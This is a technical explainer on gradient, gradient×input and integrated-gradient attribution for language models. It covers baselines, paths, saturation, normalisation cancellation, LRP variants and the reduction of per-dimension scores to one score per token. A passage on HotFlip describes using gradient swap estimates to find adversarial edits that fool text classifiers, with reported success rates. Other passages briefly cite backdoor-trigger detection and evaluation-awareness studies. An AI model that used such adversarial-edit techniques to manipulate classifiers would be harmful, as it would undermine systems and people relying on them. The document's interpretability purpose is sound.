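# Gradient and Integrated-Gradient Attribution for Text: Baselines, Paths, Units, Targets and Cost

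## What are gradients and integrated gradients, and how are they applied to text?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods that explain what a neural network computed from a particular input. Each method gives every part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word or piece of a word in a sentence, an attribution score that measures how much it contributed to a chosen output. The scores come from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Integrated gradients, which three researchers at Google introduced in 2017, adds up these gradients at many points between the real input and an uninformative reference input. Researchers use both plain and integrated gradients on language models, for instance to see which words led a classifier to label a film review negative, or which part of a prompt raised the probability of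 the next word.

The methods come from work on images and need some adjustment for text. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word such as "hate" cannot be changed by a small amount, so researchers take gradients with respect to the vectors into which a language model converts its text. Most of the difficulties with the resulting scores come from that step.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. Hugging Face's tutorial *Tokenizers* uses the example sentence "Using a Transformer network is simple". The tokenizer for BERT, Google's 2018 language model, turns these six words into seven tokens because it splits "Transformer" into "transform" and "er".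 Each token has an identification number, such as 7993 for "Using", 170 for "a" and 11303 for "transform". These numbers are only labels, so tokens with close numbers need not have similar meanings.

The model stores a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is that token's embedding, which has 768 entries, or dimensions, in the standard-size BERT. For example, row 170 is the embedding of "a". Training adjusts these rows together with the rest of the network. Looking up each token in a sentence produces a second table, with one row per position and one column per embedding dimension. Below, $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$, $n$ is the number of positions and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

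The network's layers transform these rows and pass information between positions to produce a final vector. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write the last stage of a text-generating model as $z = Wy$, where $y$ is the final vector at the last position and the matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The entries of $z$ are the logits, which are raw scores for each token that could come next. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier works the same way but has one logit per class, such as "positive" or "negative".

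An attribution method explains a single number, called the target and written $F(x)$ here. The target is often the logit of the class or token that the model predicted.

### The gradient and gradient×input

The gradient of the target at position $i$ is a vector with one entry for each embedding dimension:

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

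Each entry in the gradient is a slope. If the entry for the twelfth dimension of "simple" is 0.5, raising the value of that dimension by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005, as long as everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute adjustments during training, finds the slopes for every dimension of every token in one backward pass. One pass is enough because the target is a single number. As Liu and colleagues point out, finding the slopes of the whole final vector would take as many backward passes as that vector has dimensions.

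Plain gradient attribution scores each token by the size of these slopes. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers in language models, uses the Euclidean length of the gradient vector at each token, so a token scores high if small changes to its embedding could move the logit a lot. This score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish tokens that raise the logit from tokens that lower it.

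Gradient×input multiplies each slope by the value that the embedding actually has, and adds up the products:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.3, 0.5)$. The length of the gradient is about 0.58, but gradient×input is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, because the contributions of the two dimensions have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Gradient length and gradient×input can therefore rank the same tokens quite differently.

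Multiplying the gradient by the input follows a practice used with linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Practitioners find out what mattered in such a model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) aims to mimic this inspection for deep networks, with the gradient in place of the coefficient. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate extends the slope at the real input in a straight line to zero, so it is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a deep network.

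### Early use on text

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score to draw a "saliency map" showing which areas of an image mattered for that class. The first text papers followed its approach. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) adapted it to film reviews. To get one score per word, they treated the embedding lookup as a multiplication. Each word is represented by a column of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and multiplying the embedding table by that column picks out the word's embedding. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. This is gradient×input, although Denil and colleagues used its absolute value and computed it on a training loss with the predicted label inverted, whereas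 later work mostly uses a logit.

They ranked the sentences of each review in the same way and checked the ranking with a separate, simpler classifier. It reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, 82.84% on the top-ranked fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% on a random fifth. The top-ranked sentences evidently contained most of the information about the label. However, results from a second classifier cannot show whether the original network relied on those sentences.

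In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) drew each word as a row of 60 cells, one per embedding dimension, and coloured each cell by the absolute value of its derivative. For "I hate the movie", all three of their sentiment models had high values at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest model, a recurrent network that processes words one after another, had nearly all the saliency on the second clause. Yet this model correctly classified the sentence as very negative and classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause, where the gradients were small. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

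### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduce one cause of such failures to a function with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For any $x$ below 1, $f(x) = x$, a line with slope 1. From 1 upwards, the ReLU returns 0 and $f$ saturates, meaning it stays flat at 1.

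The output rises from $f(0) = 0$ at a reference value of 0 to $f(2) = 1$ at an input of 2. The function has only one input, so that input accounts for the entire rise. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the plain gradient gives the input a score of 0, and so does gradient×input, since $2 \times 0 = 0$.

Trained networks contain many units that flatten out like this. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient×input missed the GATA pattern entirely. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and it found both patterns. DNA letters are discrete symbols, like words, so this example is closer to text than most early work on images.

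### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient but computed it at many places. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information. For text they suggested an embedding of all zeros; whether that is a sensible stand-in for a missing word is still in dispute. The path is the series of intermediate inputs between baseline and real input, in this case the straight line $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient for dimension $k$ of token $i$ is the difference between input and baseline, multiplied by the average slope along that line:

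$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik}(x) = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, $2 - 0$, gives 1, the whole change in the output. Potts (2022), in teaching code for a Stanford course, ran this function through a standard attribution library and also got 0 for gradient×input and 1 for integrated gradients.

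For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ steps, each step being one point on the path at which it computes a gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik}(x) \approx (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.8$, a fifth below the exact value of 1. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough in most of their work, though large language models complicate the choice. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients is the same as gradient×input, which is therefore the crudest version of the calculation.

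### Why these properties

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from properties that they thought any attribution should have, after failing to find an experimental test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of altering the input. For example, if the output falls when someone alters the highest-scoring pixels, the scores may have been right, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

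*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_{ik}(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted completeness so that the scores would account for the whole output when its exact value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of all slopes, each multiplied by its difference $x_{ik} - x'_{ik}$, and adding up that rate along the path gives the total change. DeepLIFT already had a similar rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues called "summation to delta". Completeness also gives users a practical check, because scores that do not add up to roughly the right total mean that more steps are needed. The check detects only errors in the sum, so it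 cannot reveal a meaningless baseline, which also produces scores that add up correctly.

*Sensitivity* means that if the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The saturation example shows why this matters, because the gradient there gives zero to the one feature that changed the output. Any complete method satisfies sensitivity, since it must assign the whole difference in output to the one feature that differs. A companion condition is that a feature must get zero if the function does not depend on it.

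*Implementation invariance* means that two networks that give the same output for every input must also give the same scores. Without it, scores could reflect details of architecture or training that don't affect the network's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the requirement as attributions depending only on the mathematical function from inputs to outputs, not on how it is implemented. Gradients meet this condition because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps a computation takes. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT produces different scores.

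More than one method has these properties. Any smooth path from baseline to input that never doubles back yields complete scores. Economists had already studied the same mathematics as a way to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants, and integrated gradients correspond to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. However, methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition. For example, suppose $F$ returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are $(0, 0)$ at the baseline and $(1, 3)$ at the point being explained. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, since it is the smaller one along the whole line. The Shapley–Shubik rule switches the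 inputs on one at a time, in every order, and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

### From a sentence to a table of scores

The formula needs inputs that lie between the baseline and the text, but interpolating between token numbers doesn't produce usable ones. The documentation for PyHealth, a software library for models of medical records, illustrates the problem with diagnosis codes, which a model looks up the same way it does words. If the input is code 245 and the baseline is code 0, four equal steps lead through 61.25, 122.5 and 183.75. The embedding table has no row 61.25, and rounding would not help because row 61 belongs to an unrelated diagnosis. The software therefore looks up the embeddings of the input and the baseline first, then interpolates between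 the two vectors. The model can process any vector of the right length, even one that corresponds to no token.

For the BERT sentence from the tutorial, the tokenizer adds a start marker and an end marker, which makes nine positions. A common baseline keeps the two markers and replaces the other seven tokens with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space.

| Position | Token | Number | Baseline token | Attribution row |
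|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | 101 | start marker | 768 zeros |
| 2 | Using | 7993 | padding | 768 scores |
| 3 | a | 170 | padding | 768 scores |
| 4 | transform | 11303 | padding | 768 scores |
| 5 | ##er | 1200 | padding | 768 scores |
| 6 | network | 2443 | padding | 768 scores |
| 7 | is | 1110 | padding | 768 scores |
| 8 | simple | 3014 | padding | 768 scores |
| 9 | end marker | 102 | end marker | 768 zeros |

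The sentence and the baseline each become a 9 × 768 table of numbers. With 50 steps, the software builds 50 tables along the line between them, runs each one through the network and computes a gradient table of the same shape. It averages the 50 gradient tables and multiplies the result, cell by cell, by the difference between the sentence and the baseline. The markers get zeros, whatever their influence on the output, because their values are the same in the sentence and the baseline.

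The result is 6,912 scores for seven tokens of text, but a reader wants one score per token, so each token's row of scores is usually summed. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example from a software company, does this for three sentences padded to 256 positions, reducing 3 × 256 × 768 numbers to 3 × 256. Summing preserves completeness because the total stays the same. The model classifies one of the sentences, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative. The target is the model's score for "negative", so "dislike" gets a positive attribution and "love" a negative one, the opposite of the words' own sentiment.

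In their original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two text models. The first classified questions by the type of answer they call for. "How many" scored high for questions with numeric answers, as expected, but "charles" scored high for yes/no questions because of a chance correlation in the training data. The second model translated English into German. Most of the attribution for "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "morgen" went to "morning". This model needed 100 to 1,000 integration steps because it was strongly nonlinear. Both cases were offered as illustrations, and a match between the scores and a reader's expectations is weak evidence that the scores describe the model.

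### What the user has to choose

Integrated gradients are still regularly used on much larger models. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models through their most influential tokens, compared integrated gradients with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It found integrated gradients the most reliable for its purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes integrated gradients on token embeddings, much as described above.

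Papers use the name "integrated gradients" for different calculations, so two papers can report different scores for the same prompt without either making an arithmetic mistake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts its path from the embedding of a mask token, which its model learned in training to treat as a blank. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the words in a prompt that make a model classify it as a test, by attributing the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment". It multiplies the averaged gradients by the input embeddings, which matches the definition of integrated gradients only when the baseline is zero.

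*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process pictures along with text, is unusually explicit about its settings. They show how much the user has to decide before any score exists:

| Choice | What the user decides | Setting in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | How to turn the many numbers for one token into one score | Signed sum, then each token's share of the total absolute score |
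| Unit | Whether to score tokens, words, phrases or larger parts | Tokens, with totals for text and image |
| Baseline | Which input stands for missing information | Padding for the user's text, a black image for the picture |
| Path | Which intermediate inputs to pass through | Straight line |
| Target | Which number from the output to explain | Logit of the predicted next token |
| Layer | Where in the network to take the gradients | First transformer block of the language model |
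| Steps | How many points on the path to compute | 8 |

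## What does a gradient at a token embedding measure?

The gradient at a token's embedding predicts how the target changes when that embedding moves a short distance. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$ and $\delta$ is a change to the embedding $x_i$, with every other position held fixed, then

$$F(x_i + \delta) \approx F(x_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

This first-order estimate leaves out all curvature. For short moves, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a move twice as long has about four times the error.

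The common scores come from putting different changes into this formula. The table shows the results for the earlier two-dimensional token, with embedding $(2, -1)$ and gradient $(0.3, 0.5)$, and a possible replacement token at $(1, 1)$.

| Score | Change to the embedding | Estimated change in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Any nudge of length 0.1 | At most 0.058 |
| Swap estimate | From $(2, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ | $-0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7$ |
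| Gradient×input | From $(2, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$ | $-0.1$ |

### The largest effect of a small nudge

Liu and colleagues justify the gradient's length as a score by asking how far a nudge of limited size $\varepsilon$ could move the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so

$$g_i \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g_i\|\,\|\delta\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g_i\|$$

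The two sides are equal when the nudge has the full length $\varepsilon$ and points along the gradient. In the example, that nudge is $(0.051, 0.086)$, and it raises the target by about 0.058. A nudge of the same length at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect.

The gradient's length therefore measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and there is usually no word in that direction.

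*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) applied the same inequality to real changes of wording. The study put multiple-choice questions into 12 prompt templates with the same meaning and ran them through 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each pair of wordings, it multiplied the length of the gradient by the distance between the two prompts' internal vectors. This product should limit how much the log probability of the right answer can differ between the two wordings. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product still rose, so the limit was too loose to guarantee similar answers.

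The limit also applies only to the linear approximation. The derivation drops the curvature term by assuming that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, which fits poorly with a distance of 70. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Even so, within each model family, the models with higher average limits also scored as more sensitive to wording on an existing measure.

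### Swapping one token for another

Replacing a token moves its embedding from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$, so the first-order estimate of the effect is

$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g_i$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived this estimate to find small edits that fool a text classifier. It represented each character as a column of zeros with a single 1, as Denil and colleagues had done for words. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ subtracts 1 at $a$'s place in the column and adds 1 at $b$'s, so the estimated change in the loss is the derivative at $b$ minus the derivative at $a$. Each derivative is the dot product of the character's embedding with $g_i$, which gives the formula above.

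The gradient gives a fast estimate of the effect of replacing a token. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives an estimate for every possible replacement. Testing each replacement directly requires a separate forward pass, or about a million passes for a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

The estimates were good enough to find edits that caused misclassification. On a character-level news classifier, a search that kept the ten best partial edits fooled the model on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong class. Word replacements succeeded far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and found just 41 successful attacks, 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. These strict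 constraints explain at least part of the drop.

A successful attack needs only a few good candidates near the top of the list, so these rates are weak evidence of how accurate a typical estimate is. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report how closely the estimated changes in loss matched the true ones. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes errors in earlier swap estimates to replacement tokens that lie far from the original. This is as expected, because a first-order estimate is most accurate close to its starting point. Anyone who needs the effect of a particular swap should use the estimate to shortlist swaps and then run the model on the shortlisted texts.

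The earlier saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows how inaccurate a gradient estimate can be over a long jump. Suppose one token has the value 2 and another the value 0. At 2 the slope is 0, so the estimate for moving to 0 is no change, but the output falls by 1. At 0 the slope is 1, so the estimate for moving to 2 is a rise of 2, but the output rises by 1. The estimated difference between the same two tokens is therefore 0 or 2, depending on the starting token, while the actual difference is 1.

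### Shrinking an embedding to zero

Gradient×input is the swap estimate for a replacement whose embedding is all zeros, with the sign reversed so that a token scores positive if removing it would lower the target. The step to zero is also long, and it usually ends at a vector that isn't any token's embedding. The model may never have been trained on a zero vector in the middle of a sentence, and Liu and colleagues found that gradients become badly distorted when a whole prompt is scaled close to zero.

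There is a narrower reading that needs no approximation. Multiply the embedding by a number $s$, which is 1 for the real text. The chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds} F(s\,x_i)\right|_{s=1} = x_i \cdot g_i$$

Gradient×input is the rate at which the target changes as the embedding gets longer or shorter without changing direction. Whether this rate is related to the token's importance depends on how the model uses an embedding's length.

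### What happens between two embeddings

Swap estimates and gradient×input both assume that a model's output doesn't vary erratically across vectors that correspond to no text. If the output jumped about between two words' embeddings, the gradient at one would be useless for predicting the output at the other.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) examined this region in six Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a word's embedding with a blend of two embeddings and gradually shifted the blend from one to the other. With a blend of "apples" and "bananas" in the question "Are … red?", Llama 3's answer moved smoothly between "yes" and "no". When asked whether the blend was a fruit, it answered "yes" throughout. When asked to repeat the blended word, the models produced only tokens related to apples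 and bananas. Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors in between match no third word.

They then took 50 pairs of related things and asked four questions about each pair, moving between the two versions of each question in 40 steps. For each question, they divided the steepest slope along the way by the total range of the output to measure how abrupt the sharpest change was. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had sharper changes than the other four models.

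These results are good evidence that gradients between embeddings describe orderly behaviour. But a first-order estimate needs the output to change linearly, and the results don't show that. If an answer stays near "yes" for the first third of the way and flips in the middle, the slope at the starting word is close to zero and the estimate misses the flip. Asked for the most common colour of the blend, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral gave "green" partway between red apples and yellow bananas. The probability of "green" rises and then falls, so no straight line can fit it. The word pairs were also closely related, such as cats and dogs or water and juice, so the experiments don't show what happens between "apples" and an unrelated word, a padding token or the zero vector.

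### Normalisation hides part of the model from gradient×input

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ (such as $10^{-6}$) prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the average of the entries first. In both cases, if we ignore $\epsilon$, doubling $x$ doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same and depends only on the direction of $x$.

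Now take a branch $B$ of the model that receives an embedding only after normalisation. Its output is the same for $s\,x$ as for $x$, whatever positive number $s$ is, so its rate of change with $s$ is zero. By the chain rule, that rate is the branch's gradient×input:

$$0 = \left.\frac{d}{ds} B(s\,x)\right|_{s=1} = x \cdot \frac{\partial B}{\partial x}$$

The gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so the branch adds nothing to the token's score, however much it affects the output. For example, let $x = (3, 4)$ and let the branch return the first entry of $N(x)$, which is 0.849. The gradient of this output with respect to $x$ is $(0.181, -0.136)$. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $x$ gives $0.543$ and $-0.543$, which sum to zero.

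Many text-generating models, including the Llama family, normalise before each attention layer, the kind of layer that moves information between positions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement Pre-LayerNorm. The first attention layer works on normalised embeddings, and the model adds its output $A_i$ to the original embedding:

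$$h_i = x_i + A_i\big(N(x_1), \ldots, N(x_n)\big)$$

A token's embedding therefore affects the target in two ways: directly, as part of the sum $h_i$, and through the normalised copy that the attention layer uses at this and other positions. The second route contributes zero, which leaves

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}$$

The score measures only the effect of giving token $i$'s embedding more or less weight relative to the attention output at its own position. It omits everything that the first attention layer carried from token $i$ to other positions. In a model with a single attention layer that predicts the next word from the last position, every earlier token therefore gets a score of exactly zero, even if the prediction depends entirely on one of them. In deeper models, later layers also carry information forward from $h_i$, so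 the scores are not zero, but they still omit the first layer's contribution.

The result holds for the summed score. Liu and colleagues avoid the cancellation in their version of gradient×input by taking the length of the vector of products instead. The result also assumes that the model normalises the token's embedding alone. GPT-2 and BERT first add a vector $p_i$ that encodes the position, and the gradient is then at right angles to the sum $x_i + p_i$. For a branch that depends only on the normalised sum, the word's score is minus the position vector's score, which makes it a poor measure of the word.

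The constant $\epsilon$ also lets a little through. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that when gradient×input scores pass backwards through LayerNorm, their total shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the entries. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a millionth survives. For an embedding with entries around 0.01 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, about 9% survives, so the loss is less complete in models with small embeddings.

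Normalisation also distorts the other two readings, but does not reduce them to zero. A nudge of fixed size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so in such a branch halving an embedding's length doubles the gradient's length. Tokens with short embeddings then score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning. A swap estimate for the branch depends on the new embedding's length, although the branch's output does not. In the example, swapping $(3, 4)$ for $(4, 3)$ has an estimated effect of 0.317 and a true effect of 0.283. Swapping it for $(8, 6)$, which has the same direction as $(4, 3)$, doubles the estimate to 0.634 but leaves the true effect at 0.283.

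### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues found the problem by checking gradient×input one layer at a time. They worked within layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute the output backwards through the network. The total should stay the same at each layer, a stricter form of completeness that they call conservation.

Besides normalisation, attention layers break this rule. An attention layer's output at position $j$ is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions,

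$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

and the model computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the same vectors. Gradient×input credits a token both for the content it supplies and for its influence on the weights, and the two credits generally do not add up to the output.

The remedy takes a few lines of code. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers as constants. The user then computes gradient×input as usual. In the example above, the denominator for $(3, 4)$ is 3.54. With that held constant, the branch divides the first entry by 3.54, so its gradient is $(0.283, 0)$ and its score is 0.849, which is the branch's whole output.

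Ali and colleagues compared the total of the scores with the model's output on many examples. With plain gradient×input, the total tracked the output poorly, and for a model that classifies handwritten digits the two were almost anticorrelated. With the remedy, the total tracked the output closely. A second test started from a sentence of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On film-review sentences, restoring tokens in random order scored 0.664 and gradient×input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855, fixing only the normalisation gave 0.907, and both together gave 0.908. Nearly all the improvement came from fixing the normalisation, as the derivation would suggest.

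### AttnLRP

Fixing the attention weights has a cost, because the scores then ignore why the model attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the treatment of normalisation but let credit flow through the attention weights too. Where the model multiplies a weight by a value, each factor gets half the credit, which removes the double counting. For the softmax that produces the weights, they use the rule

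$$R_i^{\text{in}} = u_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

where $R$ stands for the credit, $u_i$ for the softmax's input and $s_i$ for its output. This rule does not conserve the total exactly. Softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that the inputs should not get credit for that part. The whole calculation still needs only one backward pass.

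They compared methods on Llama 2 7B by removing tokens from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measuring the gap between the two curves. For two question-answering models, they checked how often the highest-scored token was inside the correct answer in the passage. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
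|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Conservative propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On Llama 2, gradient×input was barely better than chance. That fits the cancellation described above, but Achtibat and colleagues attribute the result to noisy gradients in deep networks, and their comparison can't separate the two causes. Ali and colleagues' film-review experiment is better evidence about normalisation because it changed one component at a time. The question-answering columns are weaker evidence, since a model may rely on words outside the answer. Comparisons between LRP methods also depend on the implementation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early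 versions of LRP for transformers applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks.

The remedies change what a score means. Plain gradient×input correctly measures what would happen if the embedding were slightly longer, which few people need to know. Once the denominator is fixed, the score no longer describes the effect of any change to the input, because in the real model the denominator would change too. The justification for fixing it is that the totals add up and that test results support it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explicitly assumes, for its version of the rule, that normalisation changes a vector's scale but not the relative contributions of its entries. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image models, fixes the denominator in the same way.

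None of these rules addresses the objection in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to positional encoding, so their scores still don't sum to the model's output. A model that relies on a word because it comes first in the sentence is using the word's position as well as the word itself, and a score computed from the word's embedding alone leaves out the position's contribution.

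## How do the numbers for one token become one score?

Gradient×input and integrated gradients give a token one number per embedding dimension: 768 numbers in the standard-size BERT and several thousand in a large generative model. To get a single score, the user needs a reduction, which is a rule for combining those numbers. Let $c_{ik}$ be the contribution of dimension $k$ at position $i$. For gradient×input it is one entry of the embedding times the matching slope, and for integrated gradients it is $\mathrm{IG}_{ik}$. Five reductions are common:

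| Reduction | Formula | Keeps the sign? | Keeps completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_k c_{ik}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k c_{ik}$ | Yes | Only after multiplying by $d$ |
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert c_{ik}\rvert$ | No | No |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k c_{ik}^2}$ | No | No |
| Absolute value after summing | $\left\lvert\sum_k c_{ik}\right\rvert$ | No | Only if no token has a negative sum |

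The last column applies only to integrated gradients, since gradient×input is not complete in general. For gradient×input, the signed sum is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this dot product to score words. The mean divides every token's sum by the same number, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the sum.

Researchers also apply the norms to the plain gradient, whose entries are slopes rather than contributions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the L1 norm of the gradient. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two formulas for a word's importance, the L2 norm of the gradient and the absolute value of the summed gradient×input products.

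### One set of numbers, three rankings

Suppose integrated gradients give three tokens these contributions in a model with three embedding dimensions:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | (0.9, −0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.1) | |
| Signed sum | 0.2 | **0.6** | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.07 | **0.20** | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| L1 norm | **1.8** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
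| L2 norm | **1.21** | 0.37 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Absolute value after summing | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.7** | 1.5 |

Token B ranks first by signed sum, token A by either norm, and token C by the absolute value of the sum. Switching from the signed sum to the L2 norm reverses the order of A and B.

The signed sum is the token's net share of the change in the output. Here the output rose by 0.1 between baseline and input, with B contributing 0.6 and C contributing −0.7. Readers need this score if they want to know which words counted for a classification and which counted against it. If they want to find the tokens with the largest net effect in either direction, they can use the absolute value of the sum.

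A ranks first under the norms because its dimensions have large contributions, even though these nearly cancel. That may be a reason to look at A more closely, but it is hard to interpret as a statement about the text, because a word enters the model with all its dimensions at once. No edit to the text could add the contribution of 0.9 without the one of −0.8.

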